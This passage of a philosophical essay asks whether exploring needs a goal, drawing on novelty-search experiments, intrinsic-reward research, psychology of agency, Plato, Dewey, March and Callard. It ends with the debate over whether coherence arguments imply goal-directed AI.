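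They also evolved controllers for a two-legged robot, which had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 when the algorithm rewarded distance. The single best robot covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 with the distance reward. Early robots all fall over, so an algorithm that rewards distance favours the ones that fall farthest. An algorithm that rewards novelty favours new ways of falling, until staying upright for longer becomes the easiest way to do something new.

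These results are striking, but they don't show that ignoring the goal is generally a good way to reach it. When Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the harder maze, so that robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and the goal-based version in 2. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reports a further test on 360 randomly generated mazes. Novelty search solved more of them than either alternative, but few mazes with a shortest path longer than 80 squares could be solved reliably by any method. Mouret reproduced the original maze results in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. He found that rewarding novelty alone produced a solution fastest, while rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal produced more exact solutions.

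Further experiments in *Abandoning Objectives* help explain how the method searches. It spreads robots fairly evenly over the maze, whereas the goal-based version crowds them into dead ends. It also works when the robots' positions are recorded very imprecisely. When Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into 16 squares and treated all robots in a square as the same, the search took about three times as long but still worked. When they instead described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so that robots in quite different places could count as the same, just 11 of 40 runs succeeded.

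So what counts as a difference matters a great deal, and the experimenters decide that. Lehman and Stanley recorded where robots ended up, not how they got there, because they wanted a robot that could reach a certain place. The algorithm ignores this goal when it selects parents, but Lehman and Stanley had it in mind when they designed the measure.

### Is novelty an objective?

Lehman and Stanley describe novelty search as having "no objective other than continually finding novel behaviors". Taken literally, this means that novelty search has one objective. They are more explicit when summing up the harder maze, where they say the algorithm nearly always succeeds "when finding novel behavior is the objective".

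In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley respond to the charge that novelty is itself an objective. They say that in their field, an objective describes a region of the search space where evolution is supposed to go. Novelty doesn't favour any region. It depends on what the search has already found, keeps changing, and has little to do with the problem the experimenter wants to solve. They accept that people will go on arguing about the word, but think that calling both objectives hides a real difference.

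*Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (Stanley and Lehman, 2015), a book for general readers, extends the idea to human life and invites readers to consider "life without a destination". According to a passage in FoAM's page of extracts from the book, "better" doesn't stay "better" when a search rewards novelty, because a new behaviour becomes less novel as similar ones turn up. Someone with different experience might rank the same two behaviours in the opposite order.

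This is correct but incomplete. A corner of the maze may have the highest score today and almost none tomorrow, so the search isn't getting closer to any particular place. Novelty search, like strolling, also has no natural end. The blogger kingcnut notes in *Review Essay* that a search for an objective is over once it succeeds, while a search for novelty could go on forever. In the maze, it could keep sending robots to slightly different spots long after one of them had found the way out.

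However, the rule for scoring never changes. Lehman and Stanley show that seeking novelty doesn't require a fixed destination, but they don't show that it lacks a goal. Suppose a man on a two-week holiday wants to eat somewhere new every night. His wish stays the same, although it rules out one more restaurant each evening, and he fails if the only place open is one he has already tried. He has a goal because he could say on any given night what would count as success, even though he hasn't been trying to reach a particular restaurant.

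The objector is therefore right about the word. But in the harder maze, one version of the algorithm succeeded 3 times and the other 39 times, and saying only that both were maximising an objective leaves out the difference that explains this result.

Another reason not to draw conclusions about people too quickly is that no robot in the maze is looking for anything new. Each robot's network turns sensor readings into movements and has no record of where the other robots have been. Only the program that selects the parents compares the robots. Novelty search therefore models how a population can explore even if none of its members do.

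Lehman and Stanley also give an example involving people. On the website Picbreeder, users breed pictures by picking the ones they like, and can start from pictures that others have published. They have produced recognisable cars, faces and butterflies, mostly by way of pictures that looked nothing like them. Users who set out to produce a particular kind of image were often frustrated. Although the site as a whole has no aim, its users were not acting without goals, because they picked each picture for something about it that appealed to them.

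### Varied behaviour as the goal

Researchers who train artificial agents often add an intrinsic reward for novelty, surprise or learning to the reward for the task, usually because they expect a curious agent to do better at the task in the end. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a "maximum occupancy principle", under which the goal of behaviour is to do as many different things and pass through as many different states as possible, and food and other rewards are only means to keep doing so. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the principle as inverting the traditional picture, in which curiosity evolved to serve reward.

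The agent chooses its policy to maximise

V = E Σ γᵗ [α H(action | state) + β H(next state | state, action)].

E is the average over what might happen, and the sum runs over all future time steps *t*. H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is zero when there is only one possibility and highest when all possibilities are equally likely. α sets the importance of varied actions, β sets the importance of varied results, and γ, which is below 1, makes later steps count for less.

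A dead agent has only one action available, so death is worth zero, and the agent tends to stay alive without any reward for survival. But it values survival only as a means to more varied action. Suppose it has two actions, one that changes nothing and one that kills it, and is rewarded only for varying its actions (α = 1, β = 0). When γ is 0, it chooses each action half the time. Under the best policy, it still takes the fatal action about one time in six when γ is 0.9, and about one time in thirty when γ is 0.99.

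In one simulation by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent moved around four rooms, each with a source of food, and died if it ran out of energy. An agent that sought food spent most of its time beside one source, and an agent that moved at random starved before it had seen much. The agent that maximised occupancy visited every part of the rooms, except when the food supplied little energy, and went straight to the food when its energy was running low. In another simulation, a "mouse" that maximised occupancy lured a cat around an obstacle to get at the food. It went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time.

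The simulations show that an agent maximising only variety can appear purposeful, but they are weak evidence that real animals do the same. The comparison agents were rewarded only for food or survival, so they had no reason to vary their behaviour. A reward that included more of what animals need might have produced more variety.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say outright that their agents have a goal, which is to occupy many paths. They reject only the idea that the goal is an outside reward. Other researchers are less careful with the word "goal". *Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025), a Cambridge workshop paper, proposes societies of "goal-free" agents but describes them as driven by curiosity. It calls them goal-free because they receive no extrinsic rewards. That is a reasonable use of the term among specialists, but an agent that acts out of curiosity still has a goal in the sense that matters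 to the objection.

It is also doubtful whether maximising occupancy is exploring. In the simulations with rooms and mice, the agent plans with full knowledge of how its world works, so it has nothing to discover. Similarly, a woman who has lived in a town for thirty years isn't exploring it when she walks to work by a different route each day. When β is above zero, the agent can even be drawn to a room where its actions have random effects, although it spends less time there if it gives more weight to the future. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) extends the principle to agents that have only noisy observations and must form beliefs about what they can't observe directly, which brings the principle closer to exploration.

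### Rewards that miss the informative choice

If exploring is a goal, we should be able to say what an agent with that goal would maximise. Novelty, surprise and variety are obvious candidates. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) asks whether an agent that maximised them perfectly would learn as much as it could.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes:

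- If it inspects, the machine reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank.
- If it plays, the machine doesn't reveal this, but the display stays on and responds to the buttons with digits and colours, partly at random. The agent already knows the rule that produces them.

The agent can hear the alarm whether it inspects or plays. Inspecting seems clearly more informative. An agent that has inspected can follow the known rule and toss coins to work out what the display might have shown, but an agent that has played and heard nothing so far can't tell whether the alarm will ring later.

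Viteri and colleagues turn this thought into a general criterion. Imagine two visitors to an unfamiliar town who keep diaries. The first has explored at least as well as the second if someone could use her diary to write a convincing version of the second visitor's, whatever the town turned out to be like. The writer may toss coins, but has no other source of information about the town. More exactly, the error in reproducing a target experiment *T* from the evidence *E* is

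δ(*E*, *T*) = inf_G sup_Q d(*GE*(*Q*), *T*(*Q*)).

*G* is a rule for turning one record into the other, *Q* is a possible world, and *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. δ is the error of the best rule in the world where that rule does worst. One policy explores at least as well as another if, for every finite stretch of the other's history, it can make this error as small as we like by collecting evidence for long enough. It explores strictly better if, in addition, the other policy does not explore at least as well as it does.

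An agent that inspects with probability *s* has an error of (1 − *s*)/2 in reproducing the result of the inspection, so the error is zero if it always inspects. An agent that never inspects can only guess, because however long it has waited, its record is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never.

The table shows the results of maximising various intrinsic rewards. In the three-state and five-state examples, one action reveals a hidden fact about how the environment works. The errors come from different examples, so they can't be used to rank the rewards.

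| Reward for | Example | Policies that maximise it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely seen observations, over 64 steps or more | Alarm | Never inspect | 1/2 |
| Surprising observations, discounted | Alarm | Never inspect | 1/2 |
| Empowerment | Alarm | Never inspect | 1/2 |
| Maximum occupancy | Five states | Learn the hidden fact a third of the time | 1/3 |
| Visiting states evenly | Three states | Never learn the hidden fact | 1/2 |
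| Having distinguishable skills | Five states | Learn the hidden fact at most half the time | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Size of changes in belief (two measures) | Four hidden bits | Learn three bits and never the fourth | 1/2 |

The first observation is equally surprising in both modes. After that, the random colour on an active display adds one bit of surprise each time it changes, while a blank display adds none. An agent that maximises surprise will therefore play, even though the colours carry no information about the alarm. Empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes, fails because the buttons have no effect on a blank display.

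The last row is more surprising, because it shows that an agent rewarded for changing its beliefs can get more reward by learning less. The agent can learn four independent bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. At first it considers all 16 possibilities equally likely. One of the two measures adds up how much the probability of each possibility changes. Learning everything at once moves one probability from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, a total of 15/8. Learning a single bit always gives a total of 1, and an agent that learns three in turn gets this reward each time it changes its beliefs, for a total of 3.

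Information gain, which rewards reductions in uncertainty, does better, giving 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. If later rewards count for less, it also favours inspecting the alarm. Viteri and colleagues prove that total undiscounted information gain rewards every strict improvement in exploration when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. A reward based on squared changes in belief has the same property.

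This can fail when there are infinitely many worlds. In the alarm example, every policy eventually gains a total of two bits, so maximising the undiscounted total gives no reason to inspect. An agent that plays will become almost certain anyway, because under the assumed probabilities the chance that the alarm will still ring is about one in a thousand after ten silent checks. Viteri and colleagues count this agent as having failed, though one could reasonably say it has learned nearly everything worth knowing, because they require the error to be small in every possible world, however improbable. This strict requirement doesn't explain the failure in the four-bit example, which has only 16 equally likely worlds.

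### A score for exploring

Viteri and colleagues then construct an objective that has no such exceptions. They take an endless list of finite experiments that an agent could perform, chosen so that every possible experiment is close to one on the list. For each experiment *j*, they find the error ℓⱼ that remains when the agent has collected evidence for as long as it likes. The score of a policy π is

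J(π) = 1 − Σ wⱼ ℓⱼ(π),

where the weights wⱼ are positive and add up to 1. The score lies between 0 and 1, and any strict improvement in exploration raises it. If some policy can reproduce every experiment, only such policies get the full score of 1.

This is less impressive in practice. Viteri and colleagues show that no algorithm can calculate such a score in general. In a small study of 22 sets of possible worlds, they used a simplified version of the score to choose three-step policies and compared it with the reward for squared changes in belief. The simplified score's policies were better at reproducing four-step experiments in 18 sets and worse in 2. But an earlier benchmark had produced no wins, and they don't claim their approach is better in general. The work is also very recent, and they say AI systems contributed to the proofs and experiments.

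The mathematical result still matters to the objection because it means that exploring can be a goal in its own right, with a definite standard of better and worse, and needn't serve an outside reward. It also means that this goal isn't the same as a liking for novelty, surprise or variety, since an agent can satisfy any of these perfectly and still pass up the most informative thing it could do. The walker who refuses to hear what is round the corner may be doing just that. If she would rather be surprised than informed, she has a goal, but this score doesn't measure it.

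An agent can explore well without having exploration as a goal, because the criterion compares what policies reveal, regardless of why the agent follows them. A machine that always presses the inspection button because it is the nearest one explores the alarm just as well as a machine that presses it after calculating the score.

Even an agent that aims to explore needs more than that aim to decide what to do. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, the agent can read only one of two hidden bits. Reading the first is neither better nor worse exploration than reading the second. The score can break the tie, but only through the weights, and different weights favour different bits. Similarly, if the walker has time to see either the harbour or the hill, she can't choose between them based only on her wish to explore.

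## Exploration as a search for new goals

Suppose the walker takes the path up the hill because it looks shady. Halfway up she notices a walled garden and wants to find the way in, and from the garden she hears a band and goes to look for it. She always has some goal, but she didn't go out for any of these. This suggests a middle position, on which each part of exploring has a goal but the whole has no specific one, and exploring may give the explorer a goal she didn't have before.

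Gozli and Dolcini, a psychologist and a philosopher, develop this position in detail. They think exploration without any goal would hardly count as action, so they ask at what level exploration has goals.

### Higher and lower goals

Gozli and Dolcini start from cases like Anscombe's man at the pump, in which an agent aims at a series of results through one action. They call the results closer to the agent's body lower-level goals and the more distant ones higher-level goals. The terms are relative, since working the pump is a higher-level goal than moving the arm but a lower-level one than refilling the water supply.

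In their view, an action includes its goals at both levels, so changing either makes it a different action. Walking home and driving home are different actions even though they share a higher-level goal. Telling friends a joke and telling them bad news are also different actions, although both use the same skill at speaking.

An agent can have control at one level and lack it at another. The man telling the joke chooses his words but can't be sure that anyone will laugh. Someone may also press an unfamiliar button and find that a light comes on. She pressed the button on purpose, but she couldn't have been trying to turn on the light because she didn't know the two were connected. If the light comes on every time, she learns the connection and can then press the button to turn on the light. Gozli and Dolcini use this kind of learning to explain how actions lead to new goals. It accounts for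 her becoming able to aim at the light, but doesn't explain why she would want it.

On their account, an explorer controls what she does at the lower level but can't or doesn't intend to move toward a specific higher-level goal. Their example is someone who takes a new way home from work. She still turns where she means to and eventually gets home, but the trip now has room for other goals because she may come across a café or an art gallery.

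Gozli and Dolcini contrast this with a model of action control by the psychologist Bernhard Hommel. In its simplest form, the model represents a person choosing between two buttons. The two responses inhibit each other, and her goal activates the one that fits it, so she presses that button. Holding the goal firmly helps her concentrate but makes her less flexible. On Gozli and Dolcini's reading, she starts to explore when two links in the model weaken, so that the goal no longer activates its usual response and the responses no longer inhibit each other.

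This makes exploration look goal-free because the model uses the word "goal" only for the item at the top, so when that item loses its influence, no goal seems to remain. Gozli and Dolcini reply that pressing a particular button is also a goal. Someone who presses a button just to see what it does still intends to press it. Gozli and Dolcini relabel the two responses accordingly.

Gozli and Dolcini also reject the idea that a higher-level goal is a separate force acting on the responses. They think it consists partly of the way lower-level goals exclude one another. For a woman who thinks only of getting home, driving home and stopping at a gallery exclude each other. When she finds a gallery on her new route, she learns that she can do both, and she can form the goal of going home by way of the gallery, which she couldn't have formed that morning. Gozli and Dolcini compare this to running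 an experiment to find out which of two possible worlds we live in. They add that exploitation depends on earlier exploration, since people have to discover which actions lead to which results before they can rely on them.

This is a good account of how someone can explore without either acting at random or following a plan. But part of it depends on how "goal" is defined, because Hommel could agree that people intend their button presses and still reserve "goal" for the current task. The evidence is also thin. Gozli and Dolcini suggest that people who struggle with a lower-level goal may pay less attention to higher-level results and so discover fewer new goals, but they cite experiments that count against this. The driver in their example also has a specific higher-level goal throughout, to get home, and explores only ways of getting there. The woman who leaves her hotel with no destination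 is a clearer case.

### The moving dot

Gozli and Dolcini think that experimenters often overlook lower-level goals, and they illustrate this with studies of how much control people feel they have. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The influence of goals on sense of control*, asked 20 students to steer a dot that moved across a screen for ten seconds. Pressing the left or right key turned the dot by 20 degrees, but the keys were unreliable. Depending on the trial, each press had a 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent chance of working. Afterwards the student rated, from 0 to 100 per cent, how far the dot had responded to her commands. The instructions varied:

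- With a strong goal, the student had to steer the dot into a small square at the centre as often as possible.
- With a weak goal, she had to keep the dot near a cross at the centre.
- With no specific goal, she pressed the keys as she liked, to check whether they worked.

Over 120 trials each, the students felt less in control with the strong goal than with no specific goal (p = 0.002), while the weak goal made no significant difference (p = 0.237). Wen and colleagues think people judge their control partly by their success. The students rated their control higher when they got the dot into the square more often, even though they had been told to ignore their performance. The weak goal had no clear mark of success, so they had less reason to feel they were failing.

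A follow-up, *Divided Attention and Processes Underlying Sense of Agency* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2016), used keys that always worked, but only after a delay of 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7 seconds. Eighteen students steered while remembering three or seven digits. On a nine-point scale, they rated their control at 5.68 on average without a target and 5.38 with one, a small but statistically significant difference. Remembering seven digits instead of three lowered the ratings from 5.87 to 5.49 when there was no target, but made no significant difference when there was one.

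Gozli and Dolcini describe the trials without a target as a "no-goal condition" but argue that the name is misleading, because the students still had the lower-level goals of turning the dot this way or that, and perhaps a vague higher-level goal of affecting it. This seems right, and Wen and colleagues largely agree, saying that students without a target probably acted on their own goals. The effect of the digits also fits, because if the students were checking whether the dot turned as they intended, remembering more digits would make this harder.

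Gozli and Dolcini could have gone further. The students' instructions were to find out whether the keys worked, which is a specific question with a right answer. Someone testing a device has a higher-level goal, so these trials are a poor model of wandering without one.

Later work gives their reading some indirect support. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, had people aim at areas of a screen and then manipulated what they saw. How much control people felt depended only on whether the feedback matched their goal, not on whether they had made the right movement. If this holds generally, Wen's students must have had goals even without a target, because they still felt some control.

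But having a target doesn't always reduce the feeling of control. In a virtual-hand experiment in *Goal-Directed Movement Enhances Body Representation Updating*, people who moved the hand themselves rated their feeling of control almost the same with and without a goal (2.59 and 2.60). All of these ratings measure how much control people feel, not what they are trying to do, so they can't be used to determine whether someone is acting without a goal.

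### Looking for something interesting

Gozli and Dolcini accept that an explorer can have a higher-level goal, as long as it isn't specific. The woman on her new way home might hope to discover "something new, interesting, or fun". This is a problem for the middle position, because if such a hope counts as an overall goal, the objector can say that exploring is just her way of pursuing it.

Not every phrase of this kind describes a real goal. A goal should exclude some outcomes, so that the agent could fail, and it should affect what she does. "To see what happens" excludes nothing, because something always happens. The walker's hope that it won't rain excludes rain, but it isn't a goal of her walk if she would take the same streets without that hope.

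The goal of finding something interesting can meet both requirements. A walker with this goal turns back from a street of identical garages, and if she sees nothing else all afternoon, she comes home disappointed. But if she would call anything she saw interesting, garages included, she couldn't fail, and "finding something interesting" would describe her good mood rather than her goal.

Plato's dialogue *Meno* contains a puzzle about searches like this. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would know he had found it. Socrates restates the puzzle as a dilemma: nobody can search for what he knows, because he already knows it, or for what he doesn't know, because he doesn't know what to look for.

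Socrates answers that the soul learned everything before birth and only has to remember it. To show this, he asks a slave boy to find the side of a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy suggests four feet, which gives an area of 16 square feet, and then three, which gives 9. Both are wrong, because the area has to be 8. With Socrates's help, he finds that the right length is the diagonal of the original square. The example suggests a simpler answer to Meno, which is that the boy can search for the line because he already knows what area its square must have.

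A walker who wants to find something interesting can search in the same way, since she has a rough idea of what would count. But her standard may change as she searches, while the boy's stays at 8 square feet. Suppose crafts had always bored her until she went into the bookbinder's workshop. The workshop didn't meet her original standard, so Meno could ask how she recognised it as worth her interest.

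Living Control Systems summarises a book on the dilemma by Petrie, who thinks that an answer has to combine assimilation and accommodation. Roughly, people assimilate when they fit something new into ideas they already have, and accommodate when they change their ideas to fit it. Petrie uses control theory, the study of how systems correct departures from a target, to explain assimilation, and evolutionary theories of knowledge to explain accommodation. The slave boy's target can stay fixed, but the walker's changes if the workshop changes what she finds interesting.

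### Ends that form along the way

John Dewey, the American pragmatist, thought that people often get their goals from what they are already doing. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he describes how people might have started to aim. At first they throw things on impulse. They notice the results and begin to throw with a result in mind, and because they enjoy this, they look for targets or make them. Dewey calls an intended result of this kind an end-in-view. It guides what a person is doing now, and she can revise it as she learns more.

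The walled garden is an end-in-view. Looking for the gate gives the walker's next few minutes a direction, and if the garden turns out to be private, she finds something else to look for. Dewey therefore helps explain how she can spend an afternoon pursuing goals that she didn't have when it began. But he thinks that intelligent action always has an end-in-view, so his account doesn't support the claim that exploring has no goal. He also says, in *Theory of Valuation* (1939), that people weigh up ends only when something is wrong, such as a lack or a conflict, which fits an engineer with a swaying bridge better than a walker with a free afternoon.

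James March made a bolder proposal in "The Technology of Foolishness" (1971), twenty years before his paper on exploration and exploitation. According to NYU Stern's *The Technology of Foolishness*, a short handout on the essay, he identifies three articles of faith in modern society:

- People have purposes before they act.
- They should act consistently with their beliefs and roles.
- They should decide by working out the likely effects of their options, not by intuition or tradition.

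March thinks that the first of these is often false, because people discover what they want by acting. He suggests that people should treat their goals as hypotheses and sometimes play, which means suspending their usual rules for a while to try out others. *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* (2020) interprets his career as an argument that organisations need both rational procedures and "sensible foolishness", partly because their goals are unstable and inconsistent.

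It is less clear how anyone could tell whether an experiment with a new goal had succeeded. A man who has always wanted promotion might spend a month acting as if he cared more about his garden. If he judges the month by his old goal, he will probably think he wasted it, but if he judges it by the new one, he is assuming that the new goal is worth having, which is what he meant to test. He may well feel that life went better, but then he is relying on another standard, which March would have to explain.

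March had a chance to put similar ideas into practice as the first dean of social sciences at the University of California's new Irvine campus. *The Lost Experiment in Exploration and Exploitation* (Kavanagh, 2011) describes how the school hired some 45 staff between 1965 and 1968, most of them young. March recalled that applicants didn't need to share his and his colleagues' ideas, as long as their own were interesting. He expected more failures than successes. Finding people with interesting ideas is a non-specific goal, but it can be a real one, since it could lead the school to turn down a competent applicant with dull ideas. March admitted, though, that they were less successful at weeding out people who didn't do well. If they had kept everyone however they performed, the search for interesting people would have had little effect on who stayed.

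Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) deals with people whose standards change. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class because she wants to appreciate classical music. She can't yet hear what is good about it, so she can't have the same reason for listening as someone who already loves it. But she isn't listening just to get a good grade either. Callard calls her reason "proleptic", meaning that the student acts on a vague grasp of the music's value, knows that her grasp is poor, and expects to understand her reason better later.

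This answers Meno better than March does. The student doesn't need a finished standard at the start, because improving the standard is part of her aim. She recognises her progress only gradually, and later she can see that she used to listen for the wrong things.

But Callard's student already knows that she wants to learn to love music, while the walker has no such aim as she turns into the bookbinder's street. If she signs up for a course the next week because she suspects there is more to the craft than she can see, she becomes an aspirant in Callard's sense. Callard explains how an end can develop once someone has a first idea of it, but exploring often comes before that first idea.

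### Wanting something worth wanting

The objector can reply that all these people want to find something worth wanting, and that this is itself a goal. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, agrees that it can be a goal but thinks it is an unusual kind. His example is Kate, who as a teenager has no idea what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon and comes to care about surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal "maieutic", after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring another goal.

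Schmidtz argues that surgery need not be only a means for Kate, even though she chose it in order to have a career, because her reason for choosing a goal can differ from her reason for pursuing it. If she practised surgery only for the prestige, she would have no reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. But choosing surgery fulfilled her wish to settle on a career, and her interest in surgery doesn't depend on her still having that wish. She may go on valuing having a career, but she no longer has to look for one. Schmidtz compares this to his car, which he values all the time but has to chase only if it rolls down the hill.

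He accepts that some people never make this change and pursue their careers just to earn money or keep busy. Whether someone has made the change is a question about her psychology. For example, we could ask whether the walker still wants to bind books a year later, when she is no longer looking for a new interest.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, offers a mathematical version of a goal for choosing goals. His artificial agent chooses a state to aim for and gets a reward only on reaching it. If it chose goals just to collect this reward, it would keep choosing the nearest one it could achieve. He therefore has it score each goal *g* as

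U(*g*) = V(*g*) − V̂(*g*),

where V is the reward the agent can expect if it pursues the goal, counting later rewards for less, and V̂ is its own current estimate of this. If the agent could get 0.8 from a goal but estimates only 0.3, the goal scores 0.5. As its estimate improves, the score falls to zero and the agent moves on. A goal that it rightly thinks impossible scores zero from the start. The agent therefore prefers goals at which it can do better than it thinks, and its preferences change as it learns, although the formula stays the same.

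Gershman points out that we could always describe such an agent as solving a single larger problem, with its own internal state as part of the situation, so the objector can say that it has only one goal. But Gershman thinks that separating the levels makes planning easier, because an agent that has picked a goal has fewer possibilities to consider. The separation also lets us say what the agent is trying to do at a given moment, which we can't tell from the fixed formula alone. A more serious limitation is that the agent in the basic version picks its goals from states it can already represent. It can take up a goal it has never pursued, but it can't discover one it had no way of thinking about, which the walker may do in the workshop.

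Defenders of the middle position therefore have to concede that Kate had a goal before she began looking for a career, and that she was working toward it by looking for one. If the walker goes out hoping to find a new interest, the same is true of her, and the objector is right that her afternoon served a goal. But it doesn't follow that she wants to bind books for the sake of having found an interest, any more than Kate operates on people for the sake of having chosen a career.

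But the walker may not have been hoping to find a new interest. If she would have been just as content to come home without one, finding it was a result of her walk and not its goal.

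## Whether any behaviour can be described as pursuing a goal

If the walker heads for the river, the objector can say that her goal is to reach it. If she turns back halfway, the objector can say that she wanted to turn back, and if she drifts from street to street, that she wanted to drift. In one mathematical version of the claim that all behaviour serves a goal, anything she could do would count as pursuing a goal.

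### A utility function for every policy

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) responds to an argument that very intelligent machines would pursue goals. According to that argument, such machines would look to us like maximisers of expected utility, because otherwise we could see them wasting resources. Shah replies that this doesn't show they would pursue goals, because every policy maximises expected utility for some utility function.

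A policy specifies what an agent does after each possible history. We can assign a utility of 1 to every complete history in which every action follows the policy, and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, the maximum, so the policy maximises expected utility.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it could either twitch or roll forward at each of three steps. Of the eight possible sequences, we give the one with three twitches a utility of 1 and the rest 0. The twitching robot gets 1, while a robot that twitched with probability 0.9 at each step would get 0.9³ = 0.729 on average.

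It matters that we score the whole history rather than each step separately. Shah's own version gives the robot 1 for every step at which it acts as prescribed. A commenter pointed out that this can go wrong if the robot can prolong its own existence. Suppose its battery lasts three steps, or ten if the robot spends the second step plugging itself in. Twitching throughout earns 3, while recharging earns 9, so a robot that maximised this total would stop twitching to recharge. Shah answered that he had been assuming a process that never ends. The example also shows the difference between a robot that twitches and one that wants to twitch as much as possible, since only the second would try to recharge.

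An agent that flips a coin at every step needs different treatment, because its policy specifies only the probability of each action. We can give every history the same utility, say 5. Every policy then gets 5 on average, so the agent can't do better than flip its coin. If nothing else in its world depends on chance, and the coin could produce any sequence of actions, only a constant utility function makes flipping the coin optimal. If one sequence were worth more than the others, the agent would do better to perform it deliberately.

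None of this gives the robot a goal, even in the thin sense, because the robot needn't want anything. Davidson's schema is therefore less permissive than the construction.

### What the claim rules out

Suppose the robot has twitched a hundred times and we want to know what it will do next. One utility function gives a value of 1 to twitching forever, and another gives 1 to twitching a hundred times and then rolling forward. Both fit everything we have seen, so knowing that the robot maximises some utility function doesn't help us predict its next move. The claim tells us nothing about the robot's behaviour because it rules no behaviour out, and Shah calls it "vacuous".

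The objector has the same difficulty if she names the goal only after the walker is back at the hotel. She could say that the walker's goal was to take exactly the fourteen turnings she took. But she could have said the same of any route, and it doesn't help predict where the walker will go tomorrow.

Expected utility theory isn't empty, though, as the choices between options A and B showed. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved its central theorem, that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms. The axioms restrict behaviour much less when the gambles' outcomes are entire histories of the world than when they are fruit or money, because an agent lives through only one history and we never see it choose between the others.

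### Going round in circles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose arguments about AI were among Shah's targets, objected in a comment that Shah had missed how the argument works. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one she prefers. If she starts with an apple, a trader can swap it for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, leaving her with an apple again and three cents poorer. Yudkowsky grants that someone could invent a preference for histories in which she makes exactly these trades, but he thinks this is irrelevant because almost any environment that grades later outcomes will penalise strategies that go round in circles, which is why animals mostly behave as if they rank their options.

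This is a claim about what we are likely to find, not about what is logically possible. It is plausible wherever something grades the outcomes. But whether going in a circle is wasteful depends on what the agent cares about. Katja Grace, who also disagrees with Shah, mentions people who pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home. The airline hasn't tricked them, because they wanted to spend time in Paris. The walker also ends her afternoon where she began, with sore feet and less money. She would resemble the fruit buyer only if she cared about nothing except where she ended up.

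Other participants make the same point by dividing Yudkowsky's argument in two. We first need a reason to think that the agent cares about outcomes, and only then can we infer that it will pursue them consistently. One participant imagines a class of teenagers trading in a play stock market who don't care about making pretend money and just want the prices to show funny numbers such as 666. Anyone who wanted to could easily profit from them. Another participant answers that these teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to more consistent traders. That seems right if some of the class want to get rich, but if nobody does, the teenagers are all getting what they want.

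*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that none of the theorems cited in these arguments shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, for example, covers only which preferences a utility function can represent. One of its axioms requires the agent to be able to compare any two options. If the walker can't say whether she would prefer the harbour, the hill or neither, she violates the axiom, but the theorem doesn't imply that she will lose anything by it. The essay's argument doesn't affect the case of the fruit buyer, because the trades themselves demonstrate the losses.

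### Grace's force toward coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but thinks Shah concludes too much from this. Coherence arguments may make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out, because whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. An observer who invents a utility function for the agent hasn't discovered those preferences and beliefs.

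She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. From outside, the cars are doing the same thing, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument. Similarly, a creature that lies twitching on the ground may have preferences that conflict with its twitching. If it can notice and correct the conflict, its behaviour will change, even though an observer could easily have described the twitching as what it wanted.

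Grace's more realistic example is a software assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $1 more than the basic membership cost and still can't attend morning classes. The assistant might have wanted this exact sequence. But if it just prefers better memberships and more money, and weighs the two inconsistently, it has a reason to change.

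She guesses that changes of this kind usually make an agent more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. A creature that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start valuing the exact series of trades it has been making. An agent that stops working against itself will also get further, as two drivers would if they stopped taking turns steering toward different places.

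Grace offers these as hypotheses and admits the force can't be very strong, since people have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years. She also says the force may not apply to a creature with no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. So she gives a reason to expect goals in many agents, but no reason to think every action has one. The force also doesn't obviously work against exploring, since a taste for novelty can be consistent.

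Her argument improves the question because, if goals are real features of an agent, the objector can be wrong about them. In the same way, a passer-by who thought both couples were enjoying the view would be wrong about one of them.

### The robot that shoots at blue things

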